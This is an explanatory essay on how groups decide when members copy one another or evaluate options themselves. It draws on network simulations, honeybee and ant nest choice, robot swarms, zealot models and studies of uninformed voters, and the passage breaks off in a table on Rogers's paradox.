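A group designing a product or a policy has far more than two options and improves its solution step by step. Suppose bakers choose between yeast and baking powder, and between a short rest and a long one. Yeast with a long rest scores 10, powder with a short rest 6, powder with a long rest 4, and yeast with a short rest 2. A baker using powder and a short rest is stuck at what researchers call a local peak, because changing only the ingredient or only the rest makes the bread worse.

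A baker using yeast and a short rest makes worse bread for now but is only one change away from the best bread. If this baker copies someone scoring 6, that is no longer true. In a dense group, everyone immediately sees the first recipe that scores 6. In a sparse group, some bakers keep experimenting, and when one of them finds a recipe that scores 10, the others gradually copy it.

In a 2007 simulation by David Lazer and Allan Friedman, a network in which people saw only their neighbours did better in the long run than one in which everybody saw everybody. *Collaborative learning in networks* (Mason and Watts, 2012) reports the opposite from 256 online experiments with groups of 16 people. Networks that spread information quickly did better, and people in them explored more.

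The two studies varied different things. Every participant in the experiment had three contacts, so all eight networks had 24 of 120 possible links, a density of 20%. The networks differed only in how the links were arranged, which changed the number of steps between people. The experiment therefore tested how efficiently a network spreads information, which depends only partly on density.

Barkoczi and Galesic (2016), in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, attribute the disagreement to how people copy. They simulated 100 agents searching for the best string of 15 binary digits, in ten networks that included those from both earlier studies. At each step, an agent looked at three of its contacts and considered either their highest-payoff solution or their most common one, depending on the rule being tested. The agent adopted that solution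 only if it was better than its own. Otherwise, the agent changed one digit of its own solution and kept the change if it helped.

On problems with many local peaks, agents that copied the best performer did better in sparse and slow networks, because this rule spreads a solution so quickly that the group needs a slow network to keep searching. Agents that copied the most common solution did better in dense and fast networks, because a new discovery starts out rare and spreads slowly under this rule. Copying the most common solution gave better long-run results than copying the best performer in every network. On a problem with a single peak, all the rules led to the best solution, and copying the best performer got there soonest.

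Lazer and Friedman's agents copied the best performer, which fits their result. Mason and Watts's participants were disproportionately likely to copy a solution that two or three of their contacts shared, which suggests they used something like the other rule. But Barkoczi and Galesic do not know which rules the participants used. A direct test would assign both the rules and the networks at random. Some indirect support comes from 16 later competitions among data scientists who adopted other people's solutions only when these were better, because groups with slow networks found better solutions every time.

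Barkoczi and Galesic's results don't show that blind conformity is safe in a dense group, because their agents, unlike the copiers in Yang and colleagues' model, never accept a solution worse than their own. Their agents also looked at only three contacts at a time, even when they were linked to everyone. When they looked at nine, they did worse on the difficult problems under either rule. Having many contacts and following many of them at once can therefore have opposite effects.

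Groups can also mix rules for copying. In *Heterogeneous learning strategies interact with social network structure and problem complexity*, Pykälä, Dillion and Galesic (2026) let simulated groups compete and reproduce according to how well they did. Copying by payoff and copying by popularity could both persist, in proportions that depended on the network and the difficulty of the problem.

People can copy a contact's solution, or the two can combine their different perspectives to find one that neither would have found alone. *Copy or collaborate?* (2025) models both behaviors. In its model, networks that spread solutions slowly are better when agents mostly copy, but highly connected ones are better when agents mostly collaborate. A highly connected group can get the benefits of both if its members collaborate first and copy later.

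### Why extra contacts act like stronger conformity

Members who see one another's choices but not their payoffs cannot copy the best performer. Xi and Toyokawa, in *Collective Behavior Emerging from Social Learning Strategies and Network Structures* (2025), simulated 50 such agents in a two-armed bandit task. The agents were arranged in a ring, and each saw the choices of its 2, 12 or 22 nearest neighbors, or of all 49 others (densities of 4%, 24%, 45% and 100%). As in Toyokawa and Gaissmaier's model, each agent combined its own experience with copying when it chose.

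Adding links had much the same effect as raising the conformity exponent. Groups with few links or weak conformity mostly ended up with similar results. As links or conformity grew, the results increasingly diverged, with some groups settling on the better option and others on the worse one.

A copier with two contacts follows them if they agree. If they disagree, there is no majority to follow, so the copier picks either option with equal probability. If 60% of the group hold X and the contacts are a random pair, both hold X 36% of the time and they disagree 48% of the time, so the copier chooses X with probability 0.36 + 0.24 = 0.60. Copying is then exactly proportional, however strong the conformity exponent, and there is no threshold. A copier with more contacts can observe a 60% majority and over-respond to it, choosing X more than 60% of the time.

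The table applies the earlier threshold formula to equally good options and an exponent of *α* = 2. It assumes that copiers see a fresh random sample of the group each time they choose.

| Contacts seen | Slope of the average response at an even split | Threshold share of copiers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | none |
| 4 | 1.30 | 77% |
| 12 | 1.65 | 61% |
| 49 | 1.89 | 53% |
| All of a very large group | 2.00 | 50% |

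People in a real network keep the same contacts, who also influence one another, so the exact thresholds will differ. Most of the change comes with the first dozen contacts, roughly the number at which Xi and Toyokawa saw the split outcomes emerge.

The number of contacts per member is also a better guide than density when groups differ in size. At a fixed density, members of larger groups have more contacts, and in the simulations larger groups were more likely to split into good and bad outcomes. When each agent had 10 or 20 contacts regardless of group size, larger groups were less likely to split this way, and 10 contacts worked better than 20.

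Sparse links, where each agent copied two neighbours, helped when the better option was also the riskier one, because they led agents to try it again after bad luck. When both options were equally risky, agents who learned alone did well, and copying two neighbours made them do worse. Sparse links also protected the group only if agents kept exploring and learning for themselves. The benefit disappeared if agents overreacted to recent payoffs and relied heavily on copying.

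### Does the threshold survive on a network?

The threshold that Yang and colleagues found still exists on a square grid where copiers see only their neighbours. It may be at a different share of copiers than in a fully mixed group, by the reasoning behind the table.

*Collective performance induced by social and individual learning in any population structure* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict this. In its network version of the copier model, conformity lowers the better option's average share but never below one half, whatever the network and however much members copy. Simulations gave the same result on three kinds of fixed network, on networks that change over time, and with several conformity rules.

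The two findings are compatible, because an average share above one half does not rule out lock-in. Suppose two options are equally good and chance can eventually move a group from a majority for either one to a majority for the other. Each option then holds half the group on average over a very long time, since swapping their names would change nothing. If X becomes slightly better, evaluators choose it more often, copiers follow, and its average share rises above one half. This is true on any network and for any symmetric conformity function, even one that over-responds to majorities, provided that a copier never becomes less likely to choose an option when more contacts hold it.

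But the long run can be far too long to matter. In a fully mixed group whose members copy 80% of the time, with *α* = 2 and *m* = 0.6, the worse outcome leaves only 14% with the better option, as calculated earlier. If everyone reconsiders once per round, a group of 100 would stay there for several thousand rounds on average, and a group of 200 for several million. At one round a week, even the smaller group would typically take about a century or more to escape.

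Averaging over many groups hides lock-in the same way. If 60 out of 100 groups settle with 91% of their members choosing the better option, and the other 40 settle with 14%, the average is 60%. That is the same as if everyone had evaluated the options alone, even though 40 groups have settled on the worse one.

Yuyuan Liu and Xiaojie Chen, in *Evolutionary dynamics of collective decision-making with local social influence*, describe a way for the worse option to lead even on average. In their model, every member weighs an option's own value together with its popularity among their contacts. Option X has intrinsic value $v_X$, and each contact who holds it adds $k_X v_X$ to its appeal, where $k_X$ is the strength of its social influence. Liu and Chen call $k_X v_X$ the option's social appeal. Members who reconsider are more likely to choose the option with the higher total, and a number *β*,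 the selection intensity, sets how strongly they respond to the difference. When *β* is close to zero, the average share holding X is approximately

$$\bar{x} \approx \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\beta}{4}\left[v_X - v_Y + \frac{\bar{d}}{2}\,(k_X v_X - k_Y v_Y)\right]$$

Here $\bar{d}$ is the average number of links per member. The first difference in the bracket is X's advantage in value, and the second is its advantage in social appeal. When the group is close to an even split, each member has on average $\bar{d}/2$ contacts holding each option, so the number of links scales the second difference but not the first.

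Suppose X has a value of 12 and Y a value of 10, but Y's influence has strength 0.15 and X's has strength 0.1, as when one product is better and the other is more fun to talk about. The social appeal is then 1.2 for X (12 × 0.1) and 1.5 for Y (10 × 0.15). Most members choose X when they have four contacts on average, and most choose Y when they have twenty. The majority switches from X to Y at an average of about 13 contacts. If both influences had strength 0.1, X would be ahead in both value and social appeal, and extra links would increase its lead.

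Links have this effect because each new contact adds to an option's appeal, so popularity gradually outweighs value. In the copier model, however, members give copying the same weight no matter how many people they can see. As in Zollman's networks, who holds the links makes no difference in the formula. Six people in a row have five links, as do six people with one linked to each of the others, so the predicted result is the same. If a group alternates between networks, only the average number of links over time matters. In the example, a group that switches between four and twenty contacts would favour Y if it spent more than about 58% of its time in the denser network.

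The leads are tiny, however. With *β* = 0.01, the value Liu and Chen use in most of their simulations, X's share is 50.35% with four contacts and 49.75% with twenty. Members choose almost at random, which also rules out lock-in. With twenty contacts, an extra percentage point of support for X makes a member only about 0.14 percentage points more likely to choose it, far below the one point needed to sustain a lead.

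If members respond ten times as strongly, the slope passes one. With twenty randomly chosen contacts, a very large group would then have two stable outcomes, with either about 10% or about 85% holding X, and the formula would describe neither. Liu and Chen simulated stronger responses and found that they increased the lead of whichever option the formula favours. But each result is an average over 300 runs, and each run lasted a million decisions per member in a group of 100, which would take a committee that meets once a week about 19,000 years.

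## Honeybees and ants: copying where to look, judging for oneself

The copiers in the earlier models adopt an option because others hold it, but honeybee scouts copy one another only on where to look. They then inspect the place themselves.

In late spring or early summer, a crowded honeybee colony divides. The queen leaves with at least half of the workers. The swarm of up to 10,000 bees hangs from a branch while several hundred scouts search for a new home, usually a hollow tree. In a 2006 article in American Scientist, Thomas Seeley, Kirk Visscher and Kevin Passino described how the scouts find a dozen or more sites and settle on one.

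A scout that finds a suitable cavity flies back and performs a waggle dance on the surface of the swarm. She repeats a circuit that shows other bees the direction and distance of the site, and she makes more circuits for a better site. A bee that follows the dance visits the site, and dances for it only if she also judges it good enough. Each scout keeps returning to her site and dancing again, but each dance is about 15 circuits shorter than the last, until she stops dancing. The search ends when one site has a quorum, a minimum number of scouts present at the same time.

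The fading amplifies small differences in quality. If a scout's first dance has 90 circuits for an excellent site and 30 for a mediocre one, the totals over all her trips are 315 and 45, so a threefold difference becomes sevenfold. Seeley and colleagues call this relationship nearly exponential, but the total grows more like the square of the first dance. A first dance of *D* circuits gives a total of *D*(*D* + 15)/30, so doubling the first dance multiplies the total by three to four.

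### How often swarms pick the best site

Seeley and Buhrman (2001) tested swarms on a nearly treeless island off the coast of Maine, where scouts had few alternatives to the researchers' nest boxes. Each swarm could choose among five boxes: four that held 15 litres and one that held 40 litres, which bees prefer.

The swarms chose the large box in four of five trials. Swarms choosing at random would have less than a 1% chance of doing that well, but five trials are too few to estimate the success rate precisely, and it could be anywhere from about 30% to 99%. Scouts never found the large box first, and in two of the successful trials they found it about four hours after a small one. For unknown reasons, scouts visiting the large box in the failed trial hardly danced for it on the second day.

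With two other swarms, Seeley and Buhrman filmed dances for a large and a small box side by side. Dances for the large box averaged 35 to 38 waggle runs, compared with 13 or 14 for the small one.

"Best" here means the box that bees prefer after inspecting both, much like the merit standard used for people. Seeley and Buhrman assumed that bees prefer the homes in which colonies do best, but they had not finished measuring this.

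### Two kinds of copying

List, Elsholtz and Seeley (2008), in *Independence and interdependence in collective decision making*, built a model that separates copying where to look from copying the verdict. In each period, a scout that is not dancing starts a dance for site *j* with probability

$$p_j = (1-\lambda)\,\pi_j + \lambda f_j$$

Here $\pi_j$ is the chance of finding the site unaided, $f_j$ is the share of scouts dancing for it, and *λ* is how much scouts rely on dances to decide where to go. A scout that has inspected the site dances for a time that varies around the site's quality. But with probability *μ* she mimics other dancers instead, and the length of her dance does not depend on the site's quality.

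List and colleagues simulated 200 scouts and five sites with qualities of 3, 5, 7, 9 and 10. They first assumed that every scout inspects (*μ* = 0), and compared accurate judges with poor ones. After judging each of the two best sites once, an accurate judge would rank them correctly about 65% of the time, and a poor judge 53%. The table shows how often the best site won in 250 runs. A "clear win" means that the best site had more than twice as many dancers as any other site and over a fifth of the scouts were dancing.

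| Reliance on dances (*λ*) | Accurate judges: most dancers | Accurate judges: clear win | Poor judges: most dancers | Poor judges: clear win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 100% | 98% | 95% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 42% | 88% | 38% |
| 0.2 | 70% | 4% | 76% | 3% |

The swarm therefore benefits a great deal when scouts rely on one another to decide where to look, even if each scout can barely tell the two best sites apart.

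A simplified version of Galla's (2009) model, from *Independence and interdependence in the nest-site choice by honeybee swarms*, lets us calculate why. With *λ* = 0.8 and the same sites, about 12% of the scouts are free to follow a dance once the swarm has settled. A dance for the best site lasts 10 periods on average and leads to 0.98 further dances, while one for the second-best site lasts 9 periods and leads to 0.88. Each unaided discovery of the best site therefore sets off a chain of about 60 dances, compared with about 9 for the second-best. The best site ends up with 74% of the scouts and the second-best with 10%. If scouts ignored one another's dances, the ratio of scouts at the two sites would be only 10 to 9.

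Three combinations fail:

- If scouts inspect sites but ignore dances (*λ* = 0), the swarm reaches no clear decision.
- If they follow dances but never inspect (*λ* = 0.8, *μ* = 1), the swarm agrees on whichever site happens to attract dancers early. In one run, it chose the second-worst.
- If they visit only sites that others advertise (*λ* = 1), nobody makes the first discovery.

When List and colleagues varied the share of mimics, the best site won consistently as long as enough scouts inspected sites for themselves. Celis and colleagues' rule for repeated choices has the same two steps. Members consider a popular option, then check its latest result before adopting it.

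List and colleagues did not estimate *λ* or *μ* from real swarms, and their model leaves out the way dances fade. It also makes all sites equally easy to find. In Galla's equations, if the best site were ten times as hard to find as the others, it would still end up with about 72% of the scouts in a very large swarm. But a real swarm might leave before any scout found it.

### Stop signals

Scouts can also interrupt a dancer with a stop signal, butting their heads against her while vibrating briefly. A dancer that receives several of these signals usually stops dancing. In an experiment with two identical nest boxes, researchers painted the scouts from each box a different colour. While the swarms were choosing, dancers received 213 stop signals from scouts of the other box and 24 from scouts of their own.

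These signals can break a deadlock between equally good sites. Suppose 30 scouts dance for A and 20 for B. When scouts from the two sides meet, either is equally likely to silence the other, so both sides lose the same number of dancers. If each loses five, A has 25 dancers left and B has 15, which raises A's share from 60% to 62.5%. If the ten silenced scouts then follow dances at random, A ends up with about 31 dancers and B with about 19. This repeats until nearly all the dancers support one site.

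*Psychophysical Laws and the Superorganism* gives an equation for the share of scouts $x_i$ committed to site *i*, which in slightly different notation is

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = \gamma_i x_u - a_i x_i + \rho_i x_u x_i - \sum_{j \neq i} \beta_{ji}\, x_j x_i$$

Here $x_u$ is the share of scouts that are uncommitted. The four terms stand for unaided discovery, abandonment, recruitment by dancing, and stop signals from scouts committed to other sites. Unaided discovery adds equal numbers to two equally good sites, which shrinks any lead. The deadlock therefore breaks only if stop signals remove scouts from each site faster than unaided discovery adds them. When each site has a share $x$ of the scouts, this condition is $\beta x^2 > \gamma x_u$.

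Stop signals also make lock-in possible. If most scouts already support a slightly worse site, they can silence the few that dance for a better one found late. A large enough difference in quality overcomes this. Weak dancing for mediocre sites also helps prevent lock-in by keeping support for them low while the search continues. In Seeley and Buhrman's trials, the small boxes usually had few visitors when scouts found the large one.

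### Quorums, speed and accuracy

*Choosing a home* (Seeley and Visscher, 2003) reports that in four swarms, scouts began telling the others to warm up their flight muscles once 10 to 15 or more bees were at one box, whether or not the dancers agreed. Biologists had long thought that scouts waited for agreement, because dancers usually all favour one site by the time a swarm leaves. One swarm, though, took off while 11% of the waggle runs were still for the other box. It split in the air, settled again and left successfully about an hour later.

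An experiment reported in American Scientist supports the quorum explanation. The researchers placed one good nest box or five identical ones at the same spot. Five boxes spread the scouts out, so it took longer for enough of them to gather at any one box. Four swarms took an average of 442 minutes to leave when there were five boxes, compared with 196 minutes when there was one.

The ant *Temnothorax albipennis* uses a quorum too. When something damages a colony's nest, some of the ants search for a new one. An ant that finds a suitable site leads nestmates there one at a time, and starts sooner if the site is better. According to Seeley and Visscher, once about 9 to 17 ants are at the site, the searchers switch to carrying the rest of the colony there, which is much faster than leading them.

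A larger quorum makes the choice slower but more accurate. Suppose each scout picks the better of two sites with probability 0.6, independently of the others, and the first site to reach the quorum wins. A quorum of 11 is then exactly as accurate as a majority vote among 21 people, because one site must reach 11 by the time 21 scouts have chosen.

| Quorum | Scouts needed | Better site wins |
|---|---|---|
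| 1 | 1 | 60% |
| 2 | 2–3 | 65% |
| 11 | 11–21 | 83% |
| 51 | 51–101 | 98% |

Real scouts recruit one another, so their choices are less independent than this and the percentages are only illustrative. In Seeley, Visscher and Passino's more detailed model of a swarm, a quorum of 15 to 20 balanced speed and accuracy well, and this was close to the quorum they observed.

Few scouts need to compare sites. According to *A Simple Threshold Rule Is Sufficient to Explain Sophisticated Collective Decision-Making*, individual bees' comparisons also seem to play little role in choosing where to forage. A colony can instead rely on differences in its members' standards. *Computational model of collective nest selection by ants with heterogeneous acceptance thresholds* (Masuda, O'shea-Wheller and colleagues, 2015) examines this possibility. If ants' minimum standards are spread evenly from 0 to 10, 80%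 of them accept a site of quality 8 and 60% accept one of quality 6. The better site then gains supporters faster, even though each ant judges only whether a site is good enough. If every ant had a minimum standard of 5, they would all accept both sites, and the number of supporters would not show which was better.

### The best-of-n problem

Engineers face a similar problem when they want simple robots to agree without a leader. In the best-of-*n* problem, a group has to find the best of *n* options through interactions among its members. Njougouo, Tuci and colleagues (2024), in *On the role of zealots in a best-of-n problem*, note that it is enough for members to share their current option more often, or for longer, if they judge it to be better. (The zealots in the title are members who never change their minds, which the next section covers.)

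If $n_A$ members hold option A and $n_B$ hold B, and the options have qualities $Q_A$ and $Q_B$, someone who copies a randomly heard opinion chooses A with probability

$$\frac{Q_A n_A}{Q_A n_A + Q_B n_B}$$

Suppose that B is 90% as good as A. If everyone copies once per round, each round multiplies the ratio of A's supporters to B's by 1/0.9, or about 1.11. In a large group that starts evenly split, 74% support A after 10 rounds and 99% after 44. Nobody has to compare A with B, but those who adopt an option must promote it in proportion to its quality. If they promoted every option equally, the ratio would stay the same.

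A group can still go wrong if its members respond too strongly to a majority. If they always choose the option they hear most often, B keeps its majority once about 53% of the group support it, because it then has enough supporters to make up for its weaker promotion.

*Bio-inspired decision making in robot swarms under biases* (Zakir, Carletti and colleagues, 2025) compared two rules for robots choosing between two colours of floor tile. The first was direct copying, and the second was inspired by honeybees' stop signals: a robot that hears a conflicting opinion becomes undecided, then adopts the next opinion it hears. Direct copying worked well unless robots sometimes ignored one another and adopted the colour beneath them, which often led to deadlock. The bee-like rule was faster and more reliable under many such conditions. The results of 24 experiments with 50 physical robots closely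 matched the trends the models predicted.

### Where people differ from bees

People often copy others' judgments as well as where they look. List and colleagues give the example of someone who chooses the restaurant with the most diners. To act like a scout, this person would let the crowd decide which restaurant to try, but recommend it only after eating there. In *Independence and interdependence*, List and Vermeule (2010) propose a similar division for courts, legislatures and appointments, where members would influence one another when they draw up the options but not when they choose. In a hiring committee, for example, anyone could point out a promising application, but everyone would read and score it before hearing the others' scores.

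Scout bees share an interest in finding a good home, which this procedure cannot supply. In *The New Fable of the Bees*, a New Republic review of a book by Seeley, the law professor Adrian Vermeule points out that bees in such a colony disagree because they have different information, whereas people may also want different things. A scout gains nothing by exaggerating a site's quality, but a restaurant owner can gain by posting false reviews. He adds that groups with conflicting aims tend to split into like-minded ones, where the bees' method could still work. Splitting doesn't help an electorate, which has to make one choice for everybody.

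Human recommendations can also take less effort than waggle dances and last longer. Undark's *If Bees Can Prevent Bad Information From Going Viral, so Can We* compares the dances to online ratings, with dance length in place of stars. But a scout spends time and energy on every dance and has to revisit the site before the next one, and her support fades even if the site is excellent. A five-star review takes a minute to write and can influence readers for years. The number of reviews may therefore mostly show how popular a restaurant used to be, unlike the number of dancers, which shows a site's current support.

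Fading helps only if the dances fade at the right speed. In Seeley, Visscher and Passino's model, quorums often formed at several sites at once when dances faded too slowly, and the decision was delayed when they faded too quickly. A review website could imitate the fading by giving old ratings less weight, but the ratings would still come from people who may have visited only once.

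## Stubborn minorities and uninformed members

A scout bee's support for a site fades with every dance, but some members of a group keep their preference no matter how many others disagree. A determined minority can then get its way over a less determined majority. In such groups, members who know nothing about the options can help the majority, which seems to contradict the idea that copiers put a group at risk.

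### Fish with no preference

In *Uninformed Individuals Promote Democratic Consensus in Animal Groups*, Couzin, Ioannou and colleagues (2011) simulated animals that move together and must choose between two targets. Each animal avoids collisions, stays near its neighbours and matches their direction. Informed animals also head for a preferred target with strength *ω*, and the higher *ω* is, the less they give way to others. Six animals prefer one target with *ω* = 0.3, and five prefer the other.

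If both preferences are equally strong, the group usually goes where the majority of six wants to go. As the preference of the minority of five gets stronger, the minority wins more often. This may be because its combined pull can exceed the majority's. By a rough sum, five members with a preference strength of 0.4 have a combined pull of 2.0, while six with a strength of 0.3 have 1.8.

When the researchers added animals with no preference, control returned to the majority. These animals follow their neighbours, and respond mainly to how many are heading each way, much less to how determined they are. According to Princeton University's *Less knowledge, more power* (2011), adding one or two made an immediate difference, and fewer than ten were enough to defeat even the most determined minority. With very many, the effect slowly fades because too few animals with a preference are left to guide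 the group.

Couzin and colleagues then tested the prediction on golden shiners, a fish that swims in tight schools. They trained six fish to swim to a blue target and five to a yellow one. Shiners are drawn to yellow even without training, so the minority had the stronger preference. With only these eleven fish, the school went to yellow in slightly more than 80% of trials. It went to blue half the time when the researchers added five untrained fish, and nearly 70% of the time when they added ten.

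A trend this strong would arise by chance less than 2% of the time, but the evidence that the majority regained control is weaker. Each condition had 18 trials, so "nearly 70%" presumably means 12, and chance alone would produce at least that many about 12% of the time. But the untrained fish probably liked yellow too, which makes the shift to blue more impressive. When the six were trained to yellow, they won 39 of 54 trials, and untrained fish made no clear difference.

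### Adding strength of opinion to the copier model

Yang and colleagues reproduced this result by changing how evaluators switch. In their baseline model, too many copiers can cost the better option its majority. The extension adds $w_X$, the strength with which people hold X relative to Y. It runs from 0 to 1, and 0.5 means equal strength. The evaluators' switching rates become

$$P_{YX} = w_X\,m, \qquad P_{XY} = (1-w_X)(1-m)$$

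while the copiers' rates stay the same. A low $w_X$ makes holders of X quick to leave it and holders of Y slow to leave theirs. The evaluators come to rest when equal numbers switch each way, which happens when the share of them holding X is

$$\frac{w_X\,m}{w_X\,m + (1-w_X)(1-m)}$$

This share simply takes the place of *m* in the earlier equation for the whole group.

For example, suppose X has merit 0.6, and each week 90% of the evaluators who hold X reconsider, but only 40% of those who hold Y do ($w_X$ is then about 0.31). If 40 out of 100 evaluators hold X, 36 of them reconsider and about 14 move to Y. Of the 60 who hold Y, 24 reconsider and about 14 move to X. The share of evaluators who hold X therefore stays at 40%, although 60% of their evaluations favour it.

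The table shows the share of the whole group that holds X at each stable outcome, for the earlier conformity function with *α* = 2.

| Copiers | Both options held equally strongly | Y held more stubbornly |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 40% |
| 30% | 65% | 35% |
| 50% | 75% | 25% |
| 70% | 86% or 25% | 75% or 14% |
| 80% | 91% or 14% | 86% or 9% |

The right-hand column is the left-hand one with X and Y exchanged. Stubbornness gives Y the lead among evaluators, and copiers enlarge any existing lead. With few copiers, Y is certain to win. Above the threshold of about 67% copiers, a majority for either option can sustain itself, so X, the better option, can win only if there are enough copiers.

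With 80% copiers, though, X wins only if it starts with more than about 53% of the group. It would start above that level if everyone first judged on merit, but not if the copiers joined after the evaluators had settled at 40%. Below the threshold, extra copiers hurt X, whereas in the fish simulations even one or two uninformed animals helped the majority.

The result reverses only if the difference in stubbornness outweighs the difference in merit. For that to happen, holders of X must reconsider more than 1.5 times as often as holders of Y when *m* = 0.6, and more than nine times as often when *m* = 0.9.

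### The majority's preference and the better option

In Yang and colleagues' model, the option with more merit is better by definition, so anything that returns control to the majority of evaluators improves the decision. Couzin and colleagues make no such assumption, and write that uninformed members hold back a strong minority "regardless of the intrinsic quality or value of that view". Donald Saari, a mathematician who studies voting, similarly told Princeton University that the study shows how a consensus changes, not whether it is good.

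Uninformed members can do harm if the better option is the one that is true or safe. Five members of a committee might insist on plan B because they have read an engineer's warning about plan A, while six others mildly prefer A. Ten newcomers with no opinion would make the committee more likely to choose the dangerous plan.

Stubborn members sometimes know more than the others. In the estimation experiment by Becker, Brackbill and Centola, people who started out more accurate revised their answers less, and this helped their groups. Members who respond only to how many people support each option would remove that advantage. They improve a decision when the minority is stubborn for reasons unrelated to the merits of the options, such as self-interest.

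### Members who never change

Physicists use the word "zealot" for somewho never leaves one opinion or keeps returning to it. Mobilia (2003), in *Does a single zealot affect an infinite group of voters*, added one zealot to an infinite group whose members copy randomly chosen neighbours. Others can change this zealot's opinion, but the zealot keeps returning to the favoured one.

If people stand in a line or on a flat grid, everyone eventually comes to share the zealot's opinion. In three dimensions, the zealot affects mainly those nearby, and the effect shrinks in inverse proportion to distance. This is because each person's opinion can be traced back through a chain of people who copied one another. The chain wanders at random, and in a line or on a flat grid it is certain to reach the zealot eventually, but in three dimensions it may never do so.

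A zealot's view can take a very long time to spread. On a grid, it takes more than a billion billion rounds before someone ten steps from the zealot has a 95% chance of sharing that view.

In *On the Role of Zealotry in the Voter Model* (2007), Mobilia, Petersen and Redner model a group with two opinions, in which zealots never change theirs and everyone else copies randomly chosen people. If only one side has zealots, everyone eventually adopts its opinion. If both sides have them, the other voters split on average in the same ratio as the zealots, whatever they thought at the start. For example, with ten zealots for X and five for Y, an average of two thirds of the other voters favor X.

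The split varies less around this average when there are more zealots, but the size of the group hardly matters. With one zealot on each side, every split is equally likely. With fifty on each side, the standard deviation is about 5 percentage points, whether the group has a thousand members or a hundred million. The split follows the same beta-binomial distribution as in the earlier committee of 100, except that *a* and *b* are now the numbers of zealots for X and Y. That committee's occasional evaluations gave *a* = 14.85 and *b* = 9.9, so they had about the same effect as 15 zealots for X and 10 for Y.

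A few zealots can therefore outweigh a lot of evaluation by the other members. If five zealots for Y join that committee, the original members' average support for X falls from 60% to 50%. It falls only to 57% if the original members evaluate half the time instead of 20% of the time.

Zealots on both sides can also prevent lock-in when copiers over-respond to a majority, because they increase the share of the group that copying cannot sway. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review, describes a model in which opinions cluster around two outcomes when there are few zealots, but around one when zealotry passes a critical level.

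### Zealots for the worse option

In the best-of-*n* problem, where members promote an option in proportion to its quality, a better option can make up for some zealots on the other side. Let B be *Q* times as good as A, and let a share *ζ* of the group be zealots for B. If everyone else copies what they hear in a large, fully mixed group, A's share settles at

$$1 - \frac{\zeta}{1-Q}$$

or at zero if this is negative. When B is 90% as good as A, each percentage point of zealots costs A ten points of support, and A disappears once zealots make up 10% of the group. When B is half as good, it takes 50%.

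Njougouo and colleagues studied what happens when some members have many more contacts than others. They simulated 1,000 members, with B 90% as good as A and opinions evenly split at the start. 150 zealots among the least connected members were enough to bring everyone else to B. In further simulations with up to 16 zealots, final support for B was generally higher when the zealots had more contacts.

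The researchers also analyzed networks in which every member with at least 60 contacts was a zealot. If contacts were distributed very unevenly, B became the only stable outcome among members who copied one contact at a time. In more even networks, A kept a large majority. But the uneven networks also had more zealots. In a typical one, zealots made up about 5% of the members and held over a third of the links, compared with less than 1% of the members and about 5% of the links in a more even network. The results fit the formula fairly well if *ζ* is the zealots' share of the links instead of their share of the members.

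Zealots with few contacts had no effect on members who followed the majority of their contacts. This was partly because the simulations began with an even split and supporters of A promoted it more, so A looked like the majority option from the start.

### Uninformed voters

These models bear on a long dispute over whether voters can choose well without knowing much. *Is voter competence good for voters* (2023) traces the argument that they can to the economist Anthony Downs and describes later work on cues such as party labels, statements by opinion leaders and voters' own finances. Even if some voters choose badly despite these cues, their mistakes may cancel out across a large electorate.

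A cue is useful only if it is reliable. In 1976, President Gerald Ford bit into a tamale without removing the husk. The political scientist Samuel Popkin argued that Mexican-American voters had good reason to see this as a sign that Ford did not understand them. Larry Bartels replies in *The Irrational Electorate* that nobody knows whether Ford was less sensitive to their concerns than his rival. As in Kao and Couzin's model, a larger electorate doesn't correct a cue's errors when many voters rely on that same cue.

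Errors also cancel out only if they have no common direction. Suppose 10% of an electorate of a million are informed and favour X by 60 to 40. If all the others toss a coin, X gets about 51% of the vote and is practically certain to win. But if the others favour Y by 52 to 48, X gets 49.2% and loses. The informed voters' lead for X is cancelled once just over 51% of the others favour Y.

Bartels looked for such leans in *Uninformed votes* (1996). Using surveys taken after six US presidential elections, he estimated how each voter would have voted if fully informed, based on the choices of better-informed people with similar social and demographic characteristics. On average, a voter's estimated chance of voting for a candidate differed by about ten percentage points from what it would have been with full information. Much of this cancelled out across the electorate, but incumbent presidents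 still did almost five points better than they would have with fully informed voters, and Democratic candidates almost two points better. Bartels later put the average effect on the popular vote at three points, enough to swing a close election.

The "fully informed" vote is close to what Yang and colleagues call merit, so Bartels was in effect estimating the gap between an option's merit and its actual support. His estimate assumes that informed voters differ from otherwise similar uninformed ones only in what they know. If they also differ in personality or values, some of the gap is not due to information. Political scientists applying similar methods to later elections disagree about whether the changes in individual votes cancel out.

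In *The myth of the rational voter* (2007), the economist Bryan Caplan argues that the public systematically underestimates the benefits of markets, of dealing with foreigners and of saving labour, and is too pessimistic about the economy. In a 2006 Cato Unbound essay of the same title, he says that such mistakes compound instead of cancelling out. Caplan judges voters by whether their beliefs are true, not by what they would want after reflection, so an electorate could pass Bartels's test and fail Caplan's.

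In the models, uninformed voters can help or do harm depending on whether they follow majorities, lean the same way or face a stubborn minority, so the models alone don't show which they do in a real election. Neither Bartels's estimates nor Caplan's list of biases measures how much voters copy one another. An incumbent's five extra points could come from people following an existing majority, from a familiar name or from advertisements that millions of people saw.

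Election results don't settle the matter either. Mobilia and colleagues note that the winner's share in US presidential elections from 1876 to 2004 ranged from about 48% to 61%, excluding elections with a strong third candidate. These shares are far below the 91% majorities of a locked-in group, but copying could still decide the winner. If 40% of voters were loyal to each party and the other 20% always joined the larger side, whichever party was ahead would keep winning by 60 to 40, even if most of those 20% would have chosen the other party after evaluating both.

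## Who does the evaluating

The share of copiers is fixed in the models so far. In real groups, members can change how they decide, and if copying works better for them than evaluating, more of them will copy. In *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, the anthropologist Rogers (1988) used an imaginary species, the snerdwump, to work out the share of copiers at which this increase stops.

### Rogers's paradox

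In Rogers's model, evaluators give up some of their payoff to find out which behaviour suits the current environment, while copiers do what a random member of the previous generation did. The environment sometimes changes, so a copied behaviour may no longer suit it. Members with higher payoffs leave more offspring, who inherit their way of learning.

Suppose the right choice pays 10 points and any other choice pays nothing. Evaluating always finds the right choice but costs 5 points, while copying is free. In each generation, there is a 20% chance that the right choice changes to one that nobody is using. (Rogers has only two behaviours and a penalty for the wrong one, but the payoffs work out the same way.)

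An evaluator always earns 5 points. The first copier in a population of evaluators copies someone who was right a generation ago, and so earns 8 points on average. As copying spreads, copiers more often copy other copiers, whose information may be many generations old. The table shows the long-run averages.

| Copiers | Evaluators earn | Copiers earn | Whole population |
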